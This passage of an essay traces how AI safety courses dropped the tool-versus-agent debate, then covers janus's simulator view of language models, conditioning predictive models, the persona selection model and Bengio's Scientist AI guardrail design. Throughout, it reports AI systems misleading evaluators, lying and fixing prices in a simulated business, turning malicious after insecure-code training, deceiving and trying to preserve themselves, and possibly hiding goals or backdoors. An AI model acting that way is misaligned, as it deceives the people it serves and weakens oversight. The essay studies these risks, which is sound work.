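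Prompts also matter much less than readings. Participants were told they didn't need to think about the prompts in advance, and groups of four to six people had 90 minutes for the readings, an exercise and anything else that came up. A facilitator who knew the older debate could have spent half an hour on the chess question, but others might have skipped it.

### Courses and textbooks from 2023 to 2026

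BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that took over the course, later removed the material on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal agent is. Someone who wanted to build a separate course on such topics thought the decision was reasonable, because the subject seemed less urgent now that AGI was expected sooner, and many beginners would have wondered why they were learning it.

By 2026 BlueDot Impact's introductory course was *AGI Strategy*. Its September outline goes from the race to build AGI through loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse to strategies for the transition. None of the unit or lesson titles mentions oracles, genies, sovereigns or tools. The course could still include a reading on them, but the only obvious place for one is a lesson called "Pacing and alternative strategies". *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, an account by a participant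 who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, describes about 25 hours of study in which the real drivers were incentives, coordination failures and the capacity of institutions.

The course also changes fast. In April, BlueDot Impact offered a choice of four threats. Two of them, gradual disempowerment and the collapse of critical infrastructure, are missing from the September titles. By September the course had a lesson on responding to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

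*AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a course from the MIT student reading group MAIA, covers similar ground in more technical detail. It gives separate weeks to outer alignment, which concerns rewards that don't capture what people want, and inner alignment, which concerns systems that learn something other than what the reward was meant to teach. It covers instrumental convergence and power-seeking under threat models. MAIA's topic lists for spring and summer don't include the four types.

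The types appear a little more in textbooks. The one by EffiSciences, a French group that teaches AI safety, lists "agent AI, tool AI", the pair from 2012. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Dan Hendrycks's textbook from the Center for AI Safety, instead describes four categories of risk: malicious use, arms races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Its part on rogue AIs covers proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. These are ways for a system to go wrong, whereas Bostrom's types were kinds of system that somebody might choose to build.

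*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) measures capability, generality and autonomy on continuous scales instead of sorting systems into categories. In the traffic example, a program that displays a plan, one that retimes the signals after an engineer approves, and one that retimes them all year would be at three different points on the autonomy scale. These scales describe software whose permissions change from week to week better than the old labels did. But they include only one of the two scales that Grace had proposed. An oracle with its own goals could have almost no autonomy, and a simple timer with no goals can run a set of signals for years. The *Atlas* covers goals separately, in a chapter on how trained systems generalise, which explains what "goals" means before discussing how systems come to pursue unintended ones.

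### Why the question was dropped

Nobody involved seems to have dropped the question because it had been answered. When Ngo discussed the change in late 2021, he called the question important and said he lacked a good reading on it. The later cuts don't look like a verdict on tool AI either. If Ngo had concluded that tool AI was a mistake, the obvious text to keep was Gwern's essay, the fullest argument that tools will lose to agents. But it was cut at the same time as Drexler's argument that people could manage without a general agent.

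The texts that stayed were not always better supported. The further readings for the second week in late 2022 begin with a proof by Alex Turner and colleagues that many agents tend to seek power. According to *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a draft textbook chapter, Turner has since come to believe that his theorem is a poor way to think about the problem.

The core readings of late 2021 covered the question weakly for lack of a satisfactory text. This is the only explanation that came from Ngo, the curriculum's author. It can't explain what happened afterwards, because Ngo solved the problem during the same exchange by adding Carlsmith's report, which he still recommended as further reading a year later.

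Reading time doesn't explain the removals well. In late 2022 participants were supposed to spend about two hours a week preparing, including an exercise. The course estimated that the second week's core readings took 90 minutes, so restoring the 25 minutes of Carlsmith would have left only five for the exercise. But those readings included 25 minutes of a paper by Ngo on how misaligned goals might arise in deep learning, which had not been on the previous year's list. Ngo could have kept Carlsmith without adding reading time by leaving that paper out. Reading time also can't explain why Gwern, Drexler and Shah's essays disappeared from the further readings, which were optional and numbered a dozen in the second week.

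Lack of time is a bigger factor in the later courses. MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, so a long essay like Gwern's would be hard to fit in.

The added readings all concern deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Between late 2021 and late 2022, core reading on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, rose from about an hour to 95 minutes, and the topic got its own week. Reading on MIRI's theory of agents fell from 55 minutes to less than 30. The research of Karnofsky's old opponents was losing space too, so the course was not replacing his view with theirs. Ngo even included a prompt about whether it was reasonable for most of the readings to assume deep learning.

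Deep learning also makes the old question harder to ask in its original form. In Karnofsky's 2011 program, the type of system is a choice, because a programmer writes every step, including the final "report" or "execute". Engineers who train a network choose the data, the objective function and where the output goes, but they don't write whether the network plans or what it plans for. A member of Grace's group made much the same point in 2014. On this view, the question changes from "Should we build a tool or an agent?" to "What has training produced?" The new question is about goal misgeneralisation, deception and interpretability, which the later courses teach.

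This is the most convincing explanation, but it is inferred from which topics the courses added and dropped, since none of the course documents states it. It also accounts for only half of the old distinction. A network's makers may not directly control whether it has goals, but they still decide whether its output goes to a screen or straight to the traffic signals. A course based entirely on deep learning could have kept the second half, along with the arguments about the drawbacks of waiting for a person.

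Some of the old arguments survived under other names. In his notes for the fourth week, Ngo compares behavioural cloning, which trains a system to imitate people, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards it for behaviour that people rate highly. Cloning gives a system the least incentive to misbehave but is the hardest to take beyond human ability. Human feedback can reward a good solution nobody had thought of, but it can also reward a system for fooling the person who rates it. Ngo mentions a 2017 experiment in which an agent learned behaviour that misled its human evaluator. The experiment was a small example of something similar to what Yudkowsky had described in 2012, when he argued that a program rewarded for the effect of its explanations might mislead the user. A beginner in 2022 could learn about this problem without hearing that it had been an argument about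 tool AI.

The courses also kept the concern that people might simply hand over control. Gradual disempowerment, which BlueDot Impact and MAIA both included in 2026, is the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over more work and decisions. This could happen without any system wanting power, so the idea applies to the goalless adviser that ends up running a city because officials have stopped questioning it.

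None of these courses kept the comparison between types of AI in its listed topics. Participants learned how systems acquire bad goals, how people might detect those goals and how society might cope, but they were not asked to compare a system with goals to one without and choose between them. The word "absorption" is therefore only partly right, because the courses covered the objections to tool AI under new topics but dropped the proposal.

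### Kuhn's account of textbooks

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that after a scientific revolution, textbook writers rewrite their books around the new theory. They mention earlier scientists only where the work can be seen as contributing to problems the field now recognises. Past disputes therefore disappear from teaching, and students come away thinking that knowledge built up steadily.

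The treatment of the 2012 dispute in AGI Safety Fundamentals fits this closely. The core readings of both later versions include Karnofsky's summary of a method for forecasting when AGI will arrive. They also include a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion co-written by Muehlhauser, who helped Yudkowsky write the reply to Karnofsky. The late 2022 version includes Shah's work on goal misgeneralisation. A participant could read all three writers without learning that they had disagreed, or written at all, about whether AI needs goals.

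Definitions have a similar effect. One prompt in the late-2022 course gives Christiano's definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with a person, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". The mayor's crash forecaster isn't trying to do anything, so it's unclear whether it counts as aligned. An exercise in the first week is more open, because it starts from a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals but then asks participants for an alternative based on skills such as memory and planning.

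Hoogland and Manji planned an online textbook that they hoped would serve AGI Safety Fundamentals and other courses. In its *Preface*, they warned that a textbook defines its field, so the wrong one could establish the wrong questions and priorities. This is why, they wrote, textbooks usually come well after the start of "normal science", Kuhn's term for the period when researchers agree on the basic theory and work out its details. They went ahead because they thought a book they could keep revising would reduce this risk. They also cited a precedent in quantum computing, where the standard textbook came out only six years after the field's best-known algorithm.

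Yet AI safety had not had a revolution of the kind Kuhn described, and no side had won. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree about the main problems and threats, and adds that "agent" may be an intrinsically ill-defined term. In Kuhn's account, textbook authors can leave old quarrels out because the field has agreed on a theory, but course designers left one out while experts still disagreed about it. Deep learning transformed how people build AI, which may count as a revolution in the neighbouring field, but it didn't show whether a powerful predictor would be safe.

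The course did include other disputes. Its further readings in late 2022 included Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, Christiano's account of where he disagrees, an overview of their long argument over how suddenly AI will advance, and two conflicting models of economic growth. Ngo was clearly happy to show beginners a live disagreement, so the absence of this one looks more like a judgement about priorities than a habit of leaving disagreements out.

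The means were different too. Kuhn was writing about sciences in which students learn from textbooks and read little original research until late in their training. Participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals read original papers and blog posts from the first week, so nobody rewrote the history for them. Somebody only had to choose which forty or so texts to assign, and that choice is easy to reverse. Ngo, for example, changed a core reading in response to a single comment.

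Anyone who looked for the old debate could also find it. Pablo and Leo's entry on tool AI, whose surviving edit history ends in January 2022, points to related entries on oracle AI, sovereign AI and Drexler's AI services. Posts filed under *Tool AI* on LessWrong date from 2019 to 2025, and most drew little attention. One, from May 2024, is a request for advice on the safety of using tool AI in a large healthcare system.

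The proposal returned to public debate. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that companies should not build autonomous general-purpose systems more intelligent than people. He discussed the essay on the institute's podcast, in an episode with a segment titled "Tool AI instead of AGI". BlueDot Impact's policy course, *Frontier AI Governance*, has a unit called "The Proposal Landscape" where the essay would fit naturally, but the course's published titles don't mention Aguirre or tool AI.

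## Are language models oracles, genies, tools or simulators?

A language model that has been through only its first stage of training fits none of Bostrom's four types well, although the right prompt can make it act like an oracle, a genie or a tool. A pseudonymous researcher called janus argued this in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and proposed another type, the simulator. People still disagree about how well janus's description fits chatbots, which companies make by training these models further.

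### How a base model learns

A base model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Developers show it the start of a document, and it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). They then adjust the network to give the actual next token a higher probability, and repeat this over an enormous number of documents.

The usual penalty for each prediction is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. Suppose that in the training documents "the bridge is" continues with "safe" 70% of the time and "closed" 30% of the time.

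| Predicted chance of "safe" | Average penalty (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

The penalty is lowest when the prediction matches how often people write each word. The calculation does not use the actual condition of the bridges.

Predicting text well takes knowledge and reasoning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which is hard to continue correctly without knowing how to multiply. It also includes a story that a base model completed, in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm one. Writing this requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

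To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the network again. Suppose the document ends with "The mayor asked the engineer whether the old bridge was safe. The engineer replied". If the earlier pages are an inspection report, the most likely continuation is a technical answer. If they describe a bribery scandal, the engineer may well lie. If they are from a thriller, the bridge might collapse while he is speaking. One network can produce all three continuations because people write all three kinds of document, and the prompt is evidence about which kind this is.

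### What janus found wrong with the older types

*Simulators* (2022), which janus wrote while working at the AI safety company Conjecture, discusses the existing descriptions of language models one at a time. Janus uses "GPT", the name of OpenAI's series of models, to mean any model of this kind.

A base model can behave like an agent with goals, since its training text is full of people making plans, but the goals belong to the characters it writes. The same network will write both a villain and a detective, and both disappear when the scene ends. The philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

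Janus argued against describing the network as an agent whose goal is accurate prediction, because such an agent would try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and prevent anyone from switching it off, and training rewards none of this. During training, the network only assigns probabilities to the next token of existing documents, so it can't lower its penalty by changing what comes next. The bank forecaster described earlier could do so because its announcements affected the events that determined its score.

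This is a good argument about what the training rewards, but it doesn't prove that training never produces a network with some other aim, which janus listed as an open question. A model without goals can also still produce harmful text, because a user can carry out a fictional villain's plan. Janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis* is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own ability.

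From the outside, GPT is a closer match to an oracle, because it waits for input, replies in text and usually keeps no memory between requests. But an oracle's makers would train it to give true answers, whereas a base model's training rewards realistic text, including realistic mistakes. A base model may also follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

Users can get GPT to act as an oracle, for example by listing several correctly answered questions before their own. The results depend heavily on how the prompt is written. Janus cited experiments in which reordering the examples raised accuracy by up to 30%, and presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised it by 400%. A low score may therefore reflect a poor prompt, so people who treat GPT as an oracle tend to underestimate it. They may also overlook how much it gains from working through a problem in stages,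 with each piece of text becoming part of the next prompt.

Janus gives tools and genies only a few lines. People use GPT as a tool for drafting and coding, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow commands like a genie, but in janus's view each use draws on only part of what the network learned from human writing. The argument about tools is weaker than it looks, because janus defined a tool as a system optimised for one specific task. Janus's example was Google Maps, which Karnofsky had also used, but he cared that the software displayed its results and had no wishes, and he allowed that a tool might be very general. A base model with a person reading its output meets those conditions quite well, though it lacks the step in Karnofsky's program that scores possible actions for the user.

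The last description is mimicry, in which a system learns to copy somebody's behaviour. Janus objected that GPT can continue situations that appear nowhere in its training data, because it has learned how the parts of language combine. Janus also claimed that a predictor can outperform its examples, citing the Decision Transformer, a program that supposedly rivalled the best systems of its kind after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run such experiments reported that, with random data, the program reached only 4% of its performance with expert data. This second claim therefore needs better evidence, though Janus's first objection does not depend on it.

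Janus's own proposal compares the network, which janus called the *simulator*, to the laws of physics. The network is a rule for getting from one state of a text to the next, and the characters and processes that appear in the text are *simulacra*. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics governed every movement of the pen. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT may show only that this prompt produced a simulacrum who didn't know the answer.

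The prompt about the bridge shows what each description would lead you to expect.

| If a base model were … | … it would continue the prompt with | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Whatever text served its own aim | The text suits the document, and no single aim persists across documents |
| An oracle | The truth about the bridge | A lie is sometimes the likelier text |
| A tool | The result of one job, such as a safety score | The same network also continues recipes and sonnets |
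| A genie | Nothing until somebody gave an order | It continues without an order, and may follow an order with more orders |
| A mimic | Words copied from one real engineer | This engineer and bridge may appear nowhere in the data |
| A simulator | One plausible reply out of many | This is what happens |

The distinction between simulator and simulacrum splits the question that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about in two, because the network might have no goals while an engineer it simulates in text has several. That combination is hard to describe with only the words "tool" and "agent".

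### How others retold the types

Janus's summary lists agents, oracles, genies, tools and simulators, with "agent" replacing "sovereign". GPT wrote part of the definition of "simulator", and janus used this to test whether the name suggested the right meaning.

A popular 2023 blog summary of the essay cut the older list to agent, genie and oracle, and presented them as three motivational systems that researchers had spent the 2010s comparing for safety. Tool AI comes up only later in the post, as Drexler's argument, without any mention of Karnofsky.

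The new name changes the meaning of the list. Bostrom's sovereigns and genies are both agents, because both choose actions for their expected outcomes. If only one type is called an agent, readers may assume that the others have no goals. The blog summary partly corrects that impression by mentioning Bostrom's concern that an oracle might be an agent whose goal is to answer questions.

One commenter on janus's essay quoted the title of Bostrom's chapter and argued that language models were none of the things it named. The commenter thought that anyone who claimed to have been right about everything in 2014 was ignoring a shocking development. That is fair criticism of anyone who treated Bostrom's list as complete. But Bostrom was comparing approaches to control, and what he wrote about the systems on his list could still be right even if language models aren't among them.

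No course is known to assign *Simulators*, although some courses publish only their unit titles, not their readings. People found it outside courses. LessWrong's editors promoted it, one reader credited it with starting their interest in alignment, and a later book collected janus's early work. A newcomer in 2023 could easily have first encountered Bostrom's types in *Simulators*, which lists them as things that GPT is not.

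### Asking a predictor for something useful

If a base model continues whatever document it is given, people could try to get valuable work from it by writing the start of a document likely to contain that work. Giving a model information that makes the desired text likely is called *conditioning*. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues try to explain how to do this safely when nobody knows how to make a model reveal everything it has learned.

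If researchers ask a language model to solve a hard problem in AI safety by writing as a superintelligence, it may imitate a person pretending to be one, because people wrote its training data. A commenter on janus's essay suggested labelling every training document with its date and source. Researchers could then request a highly cited scientific paper from 2040, and the labels would help the model distinguish that request from science fiction.

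However, the most likely author of such a paper might be an AI system. Suppose the model predicts that AI systems will write 20% of papers in 2040, and that 40% of those will contain a brilliant solution, compared with 1% of papers by people. Then 8% of all papers would be brilliant and written by AI, and 0.8% would be brilliant and written by people. Prompting the model for a brilliant paper therefore raises the probability of an AI author from 20% to 91%. If the model also predicts that the AI systems of 2040 will have harmful aims, it may produce a paper designed to mislead its readers.

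*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as one of several potentially fatal problems, particularly because the operators may not realise the model is predicting another AI system. Hubinger and colleagues were still hopeful about careful conditioning. For example, the operators could ask for a paper from a world where nobody had built advanced AI, though the model might then treat the document as fiction.

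Even if a language model has no goals, it poses a problem similar to the one oracles pose. Its operators still receive text that may have been chosen for its effect on them, and its predictions can become self-confirming once people act on them. Bostrom's advice to ask questions whose answers are easy to check still helps, because a correct proof is correct no matter whom the model was imitating.

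### Does predicting text mean simulating its author?

Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model predicting the page from left to right reaches 8,633 first and has to find the factors. It can't simply repeat the author's multiplication, because it doesn't have the factors yet. With much larger primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes enormously difficult, so perfect prediction can require more skill than the author has.

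A defender replied that people were reading too much into the word "simulator". In the defender's view, the text is the state of a small world, and the network supplies the rule for moving to the next state. This view doesn't require the network to contain a running model of the author, let alone of the Earth. Janus later wrote that the essay mostly makes obvious points and that people who found it controversial had generally misunderstood it.

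The narrower claim is easy to defend, but it explains less. One critic complained that "it was simulating someone who would say that" barely explains why GPT-4 gave an answer. Another reader noticed that a base model would finish a magazine article and then add a publication date and "All rights reserved". That behaviour makes sense if the model is continuing a document, but not if it is imitating a person.

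People also disagreed about how far ahead training makes a network look. Janus's argument relied on training penalizing the network one token at a time. But as janus acknowledged in a footnote, the network reuses earlier calculations when it predicts later tokens, so training also improves those calculations for their later use. Training therefore rewards preparing for later tokens, but not steering the text, because the text is already fixed during training.

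### What assistant training changes

Almost nobody outside research uses a base model directly. Companies turn base models into chatbots, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. *Simulators* left the effect of this training as an open question, and a commenter urged janus to write more about it.

Janus answered with a result from the mathematics of this training. Developers often penalise the network for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal solution is:

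new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

With β = 1, this has the form of an ordinary update on evidence. The model remains a simulator, and the ratings act as extra information about what kind of text it is continuing. But janus wrote that companies used much smaller values of β, such as 0.001, which is like counting the same evidence 1,000 times.

Suppose a base model has a 90% chance of replying as a frank adviser and a 10% chance of replying as a flatterer, and the ratings favour the flatterer by 1%. Counting this evidence once raises the flatterer's share to 10.1%, and counting it 1,000 times raises it to 99.96%. This is an extreme case, because developers stop training long before it reaches the ideal solution, but it shows how a simulator of many characters could come to produce almost only one.

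The 2023 blog summary described ChatGPT similarly. Its author had thought that the extra training turned the simulator into an oracle, genie or agent, but now thought that ChatGPT was still a simulator that always simulated the same helpful assistant. The author added that a pure simulator might not be worrying, but one that successfully simulates an agent could be dangerous in all the usual ways.

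In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. On this view, people can discuss what the character believes or fears without claiming that the network believes or fears anything. The distinction between character and network matters less for safety if the chatbot can send emails or run programs, because a chatbot playing a character who resists shutdown can then take real actions to resist it.

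### The assistant as a character

In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argued that AI companies had only partly defined the assistant character. They had specified that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, but the model had to fill in what sort of person behaves that way. A commenter pointed out that many characters could pass the same training, including one who only pretends to share the developers' aims.

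This makes stories about AI important, because the model can draw on them to fill the gap. Hubinger agreed with most of the essay but doubted that writing about possible alignment problems does much to cause them. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tice and others increased the share of training text that described AI behaving badly. The finished assistant behaved worse, while more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. This supports nostalgebraist on the direction of the effect, but leaves open how much ordinary discussion matters, since the researchers increased the amount deliberately.

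*The Persona Selection Model* turns these ideas into a testable claim. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit janus, Hubinger, Shanahan and nostalgebraist, among others, with earlier versions of the idea. They suggest predicting a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would give the response it contains.

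This helps to explain why a model trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it also began to express a wish to harm people. Somebody who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training is evidence about the Assistant's character and can change more than its coding habits. When researchers used the same code but changed the prompts to request insecure code, the broader malice did not appear.

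Studies of the networks' internal activity support the same view. One group found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Anthropic identified "persona vectors", patterns of activity that control character traits, including a tendency to flatter users or make things up. Another study found that a pattern linked to the Assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. The findings could have been different, since later training might have built the Assistant from scratch. But Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding patterns carried over from the base model than new ones.

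Some behaviour fits the theory badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one of Anthropic's Claude models worked out privately that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant but had learned contradictory things about how it responds. This is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as support and anything else counts as a failed performance. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists a 2026 post by nostalgebraist titled "LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent".

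Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour. The network might resemble an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, much like the tool without wishes that Karnofsky imagined. Developers could then concentrate on giving the Assistant a good character. But the network might instead have hidden aims and play the Assistant only because this serves them, like the goal-driven oracle that Yudkowsky feared. In that case, the Assistant's good character could hide the network's aims.

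A chatbot's actions may not reveal whether it is simulating a character or is a hidden agent with its own goals. When developers had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business for maximum profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. A model simulating a ruthless executive from a novel would do the same, and so would a hidden agent that needed money for its goals.

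## Is Scientist AI an oracle under another name?

Scientist AI would function as an oracle, since people would ask it questions and it would return probabilities. Its novelty is mostly in the training, which its designers hope will produce a system with no goals and therefore no reason to distort its answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that AI companies were racing to build. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a professor at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner.

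### A definition of agency with three parts

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A spam filter that learns only to estimate probabilities accurately has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers counted mistakes about one category of email twice.

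"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in order to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most accidents of that kind. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to output probabilities and, if the training works, it has no goals.

The design has two components. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and an *inference machine* uses the theories to answer questions. The world model does not settle on one theory. It weights each by how short it is and how well it explains the data:

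weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

Suppose the mayor asks whether street lights would reduce crashes on a certain road. One theory blames speeding and takes 20 bits to write down. Another blames darkness and takes 22 bits, so the speeding theory starts with a fourfold advantage. If the crash records are three times as likely under the darkness theory, the odds fall to 4 to 3. The speeding theory gives the lights a 10% chance of helping, and the darkness theory gives them 80%. The inference machine averages the two:

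4/7 × 10% + 3/7 × 80% = 40%

A program that used only the leading theory would output 10%. Such overconfidence is dangerous when the question is whether an action will hurt someone.

No computer could list every theory, so neural networks would approximate both calculations. The inference machine could train on cases generated by the world model, much as a Go program trains on games generated from the rules. With more computing power, its answers should approach the one probability for each question that is correct given the data and the preference for short theories. That answer may still be wrong about the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

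The system would also treat text differently from a language model. A base model trained on "the engineer says the bridge is safe" learns what engineers say. Scientist AI would record that the engineer made the claim, then consider possible causes of it, such as the condition of the bridge or a bribe. The mayor could then ask about the bridge itself, which addresses janus's complaint that GPT's training rewards realistic text instead of true answers.

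Several features of the design are meant to keep the system from having goals. It trains on a fixed set of data, so it cannot improve its score by changing the world. Each consistent question has a single best answer, so the system never has to choose between equally good ones. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. A theory that includes a hidden agenda is also longer, so it starts with less weight, and ten extra bits would divide that weight by 1,024. This argument assumes that the agenda does not help the theory explain the data, and Bengio and colleagues say that the danger needs more research.

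### Research, guardrails and safer superintelligence

The first of three intended uses is scientific research. The system would compare theories and suggest the experiment likely to reduce uncertainty the most. The mayor, for instance, would probably learn more from lighting half of the road than from another year of the same crash records. People would run the experiment and add the results to the data. This partly answers Gwern's argument that agents learn faster because they choose their data, because the system would choose experiments without running them.

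The second use is as a guardrail that checks the actions another AI system proposes. Suppose an agent runs the city's traffic signals and proposes to shorten the pedestrian signals at 12 crossings so that ambulances can get through. The city has told the agent not to increase serious injuries, and the city's threshold for blocking a plan is a 5% risk of breaking that rule. The rule has two plausible readings.

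| Reading of the rule | Probability that the city meant this | Chance that the plan breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No increase across the whole city | 80% | 2% |
| No increase at any one crossing | 20% | 15% |

The average risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%, so the plan passes. If the network's estimate could be wrong by one percentage point, a cautious operator would use 5.6% and block it. Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which uses the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading. That probability is at least 15% here, so the guardrail would block the plan even with a perfect estimate. The stricter test is better at catching loopholes, but it would stop many useful plans, because almost any change to a city's streets makes some crossing a little worse.

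The short-term plan for Scientist AI is to adapt an existing language model to do this job. A system trained from scratch would later replace it, since a model that learned by imitating people may have picked up human aims.

The third use is to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. An untrusted agent helping with this work might hide a back door in the code. Bengio and colleagues think people may eventually need a safe agent to defend themselves against a rogue one, so they do not present AI without goals as a permanent substitute for agents. The plan resembles Bostrom's 2005 suggestion that people could ask an oracle how to build more ambitious AI safely.

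### LawZero and its 2026 safety argument

On 3 June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit to develop the design. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he did so because of evidence that leading AI models were starting to deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Its backers included Jaan Tallinn, who had questioned Karnofsky about a very similar machine in 2011.

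*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), released by LawZero in July, gives a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with harmful aims. The argument's main condition is *consequence-invariant* training, which means that developers never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose the mayor's engineers have two versions of a crash predictor, and the council saves more lives when it reads the second version's forecasts. The engineers cannot choose the second version for that reason, but they can choose it if it fits the existing records better. Later crash records can go into the data for a new predictor, but only as evidence about crashes.

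They illustrate the condition with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, where each published forecast affects the odds of the next step. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 would push it up from below and down from above. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image situations alike, so any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5, and it cannot steer to 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The condition rules out many hidden goals, but not all.

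The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the untrained predictors were sorted into groups with similar training scores, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

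Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail underestimates 30 separate risks, and a random predictor has a one-in-ten chance of underestimating each. If the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10³⁰ would make all of them. But the errors might not be independent, since a single bias, such as underestimating every slow-moving risk, could cause all 30. Such biases would increase R or C, and the theorem does not show that either is small. Bengio and colleagues give plausible reasons to think they are, but no measurements.

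Other parts of the argument remain to be built or tested. The paper lists requirements for a program that separates claims from facts but does not supply one. By the paper's own account, outside tests could hardly confirm that training was consequence-invariant. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the predictor.

The exclusion of agents reflects a change in what Bengio and colleagues claim about agency. In 2025, they described Scientist AI as non-agentic and listed turning it into an agent among the ways it could go wrong. In 2026, they claimed only that the predictor has no goals. Separate code, called a scaffold, supplies any agency the wider system needs, so the whole system may be an agent. Bengio described the approach similarly in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, saying that the system relied on "a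 non-agentic foundation that is a predictor".

### How it relates to the older proposals

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls Scientist AI's design "similar to the previously studied notions of AI oracles" and cites Bostrom's book, the 2012 Oxford paper, and Armstrong and O'Rorke. Their 2026 paper draws a sharper contrast. They write that earlier researchers tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas LawZero wants to train an AI system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

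That is a fair description of much of the Oxford paper, but in 2011 Karnofsky had proposed a machine without wishes, and Grace had noted that some people used "oracle" for a question-answerer without goals. Scientist AI is closest to Karnofsky's tool. Karnofsky never explained how to build the tool's "predict" step safely, which was Tallinn's main complaint. Bengio and colleagues have written a detailed proposal for that step, which is their largest advance on the 2012 debate.

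BlueDot Impact recorded an audio version of the 2025 Scientist AI paper for its course readings, though the recording does not show whether the paper is required or optional. The paper cites the Oxford paper and Bostrom's book. The core readings of the later AGI Safety Fundamentals curricula did not include the book's chapter on the four types.

### Manipulative answers

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept the basic objection that an oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers. An oracle that wanted its forecasts to be accurate in the long term might try to make the world more predictable. They reply that their system would not want anything, and that its output is a number determined by the evidence.

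Bostrom had already described oracles that reply only with yes, no or a probability, but Scientist AI's training is newer. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried mostly about an oracle with the goal of answering well, and Scientist AI's developers try to avoid creating even that goal. The point about a single correct answer holds fully only for a perfectly trained network. A real network makes errors, so anyone arguing that the system is safe has to show that those errors will not form a harmful pattern.

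Yudkowsky's harder question was how a program would choose its explanations. In the 2026 design, a part called the Explainer suggests statements relevant to the query, such as "most crashes on this road happen after dark", and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Training favours statements that improve the prediction, whether or not they please the reader. This is a better rule than the ones Yudkowsky criticised, which rewarded an explanation for its effect on the user.

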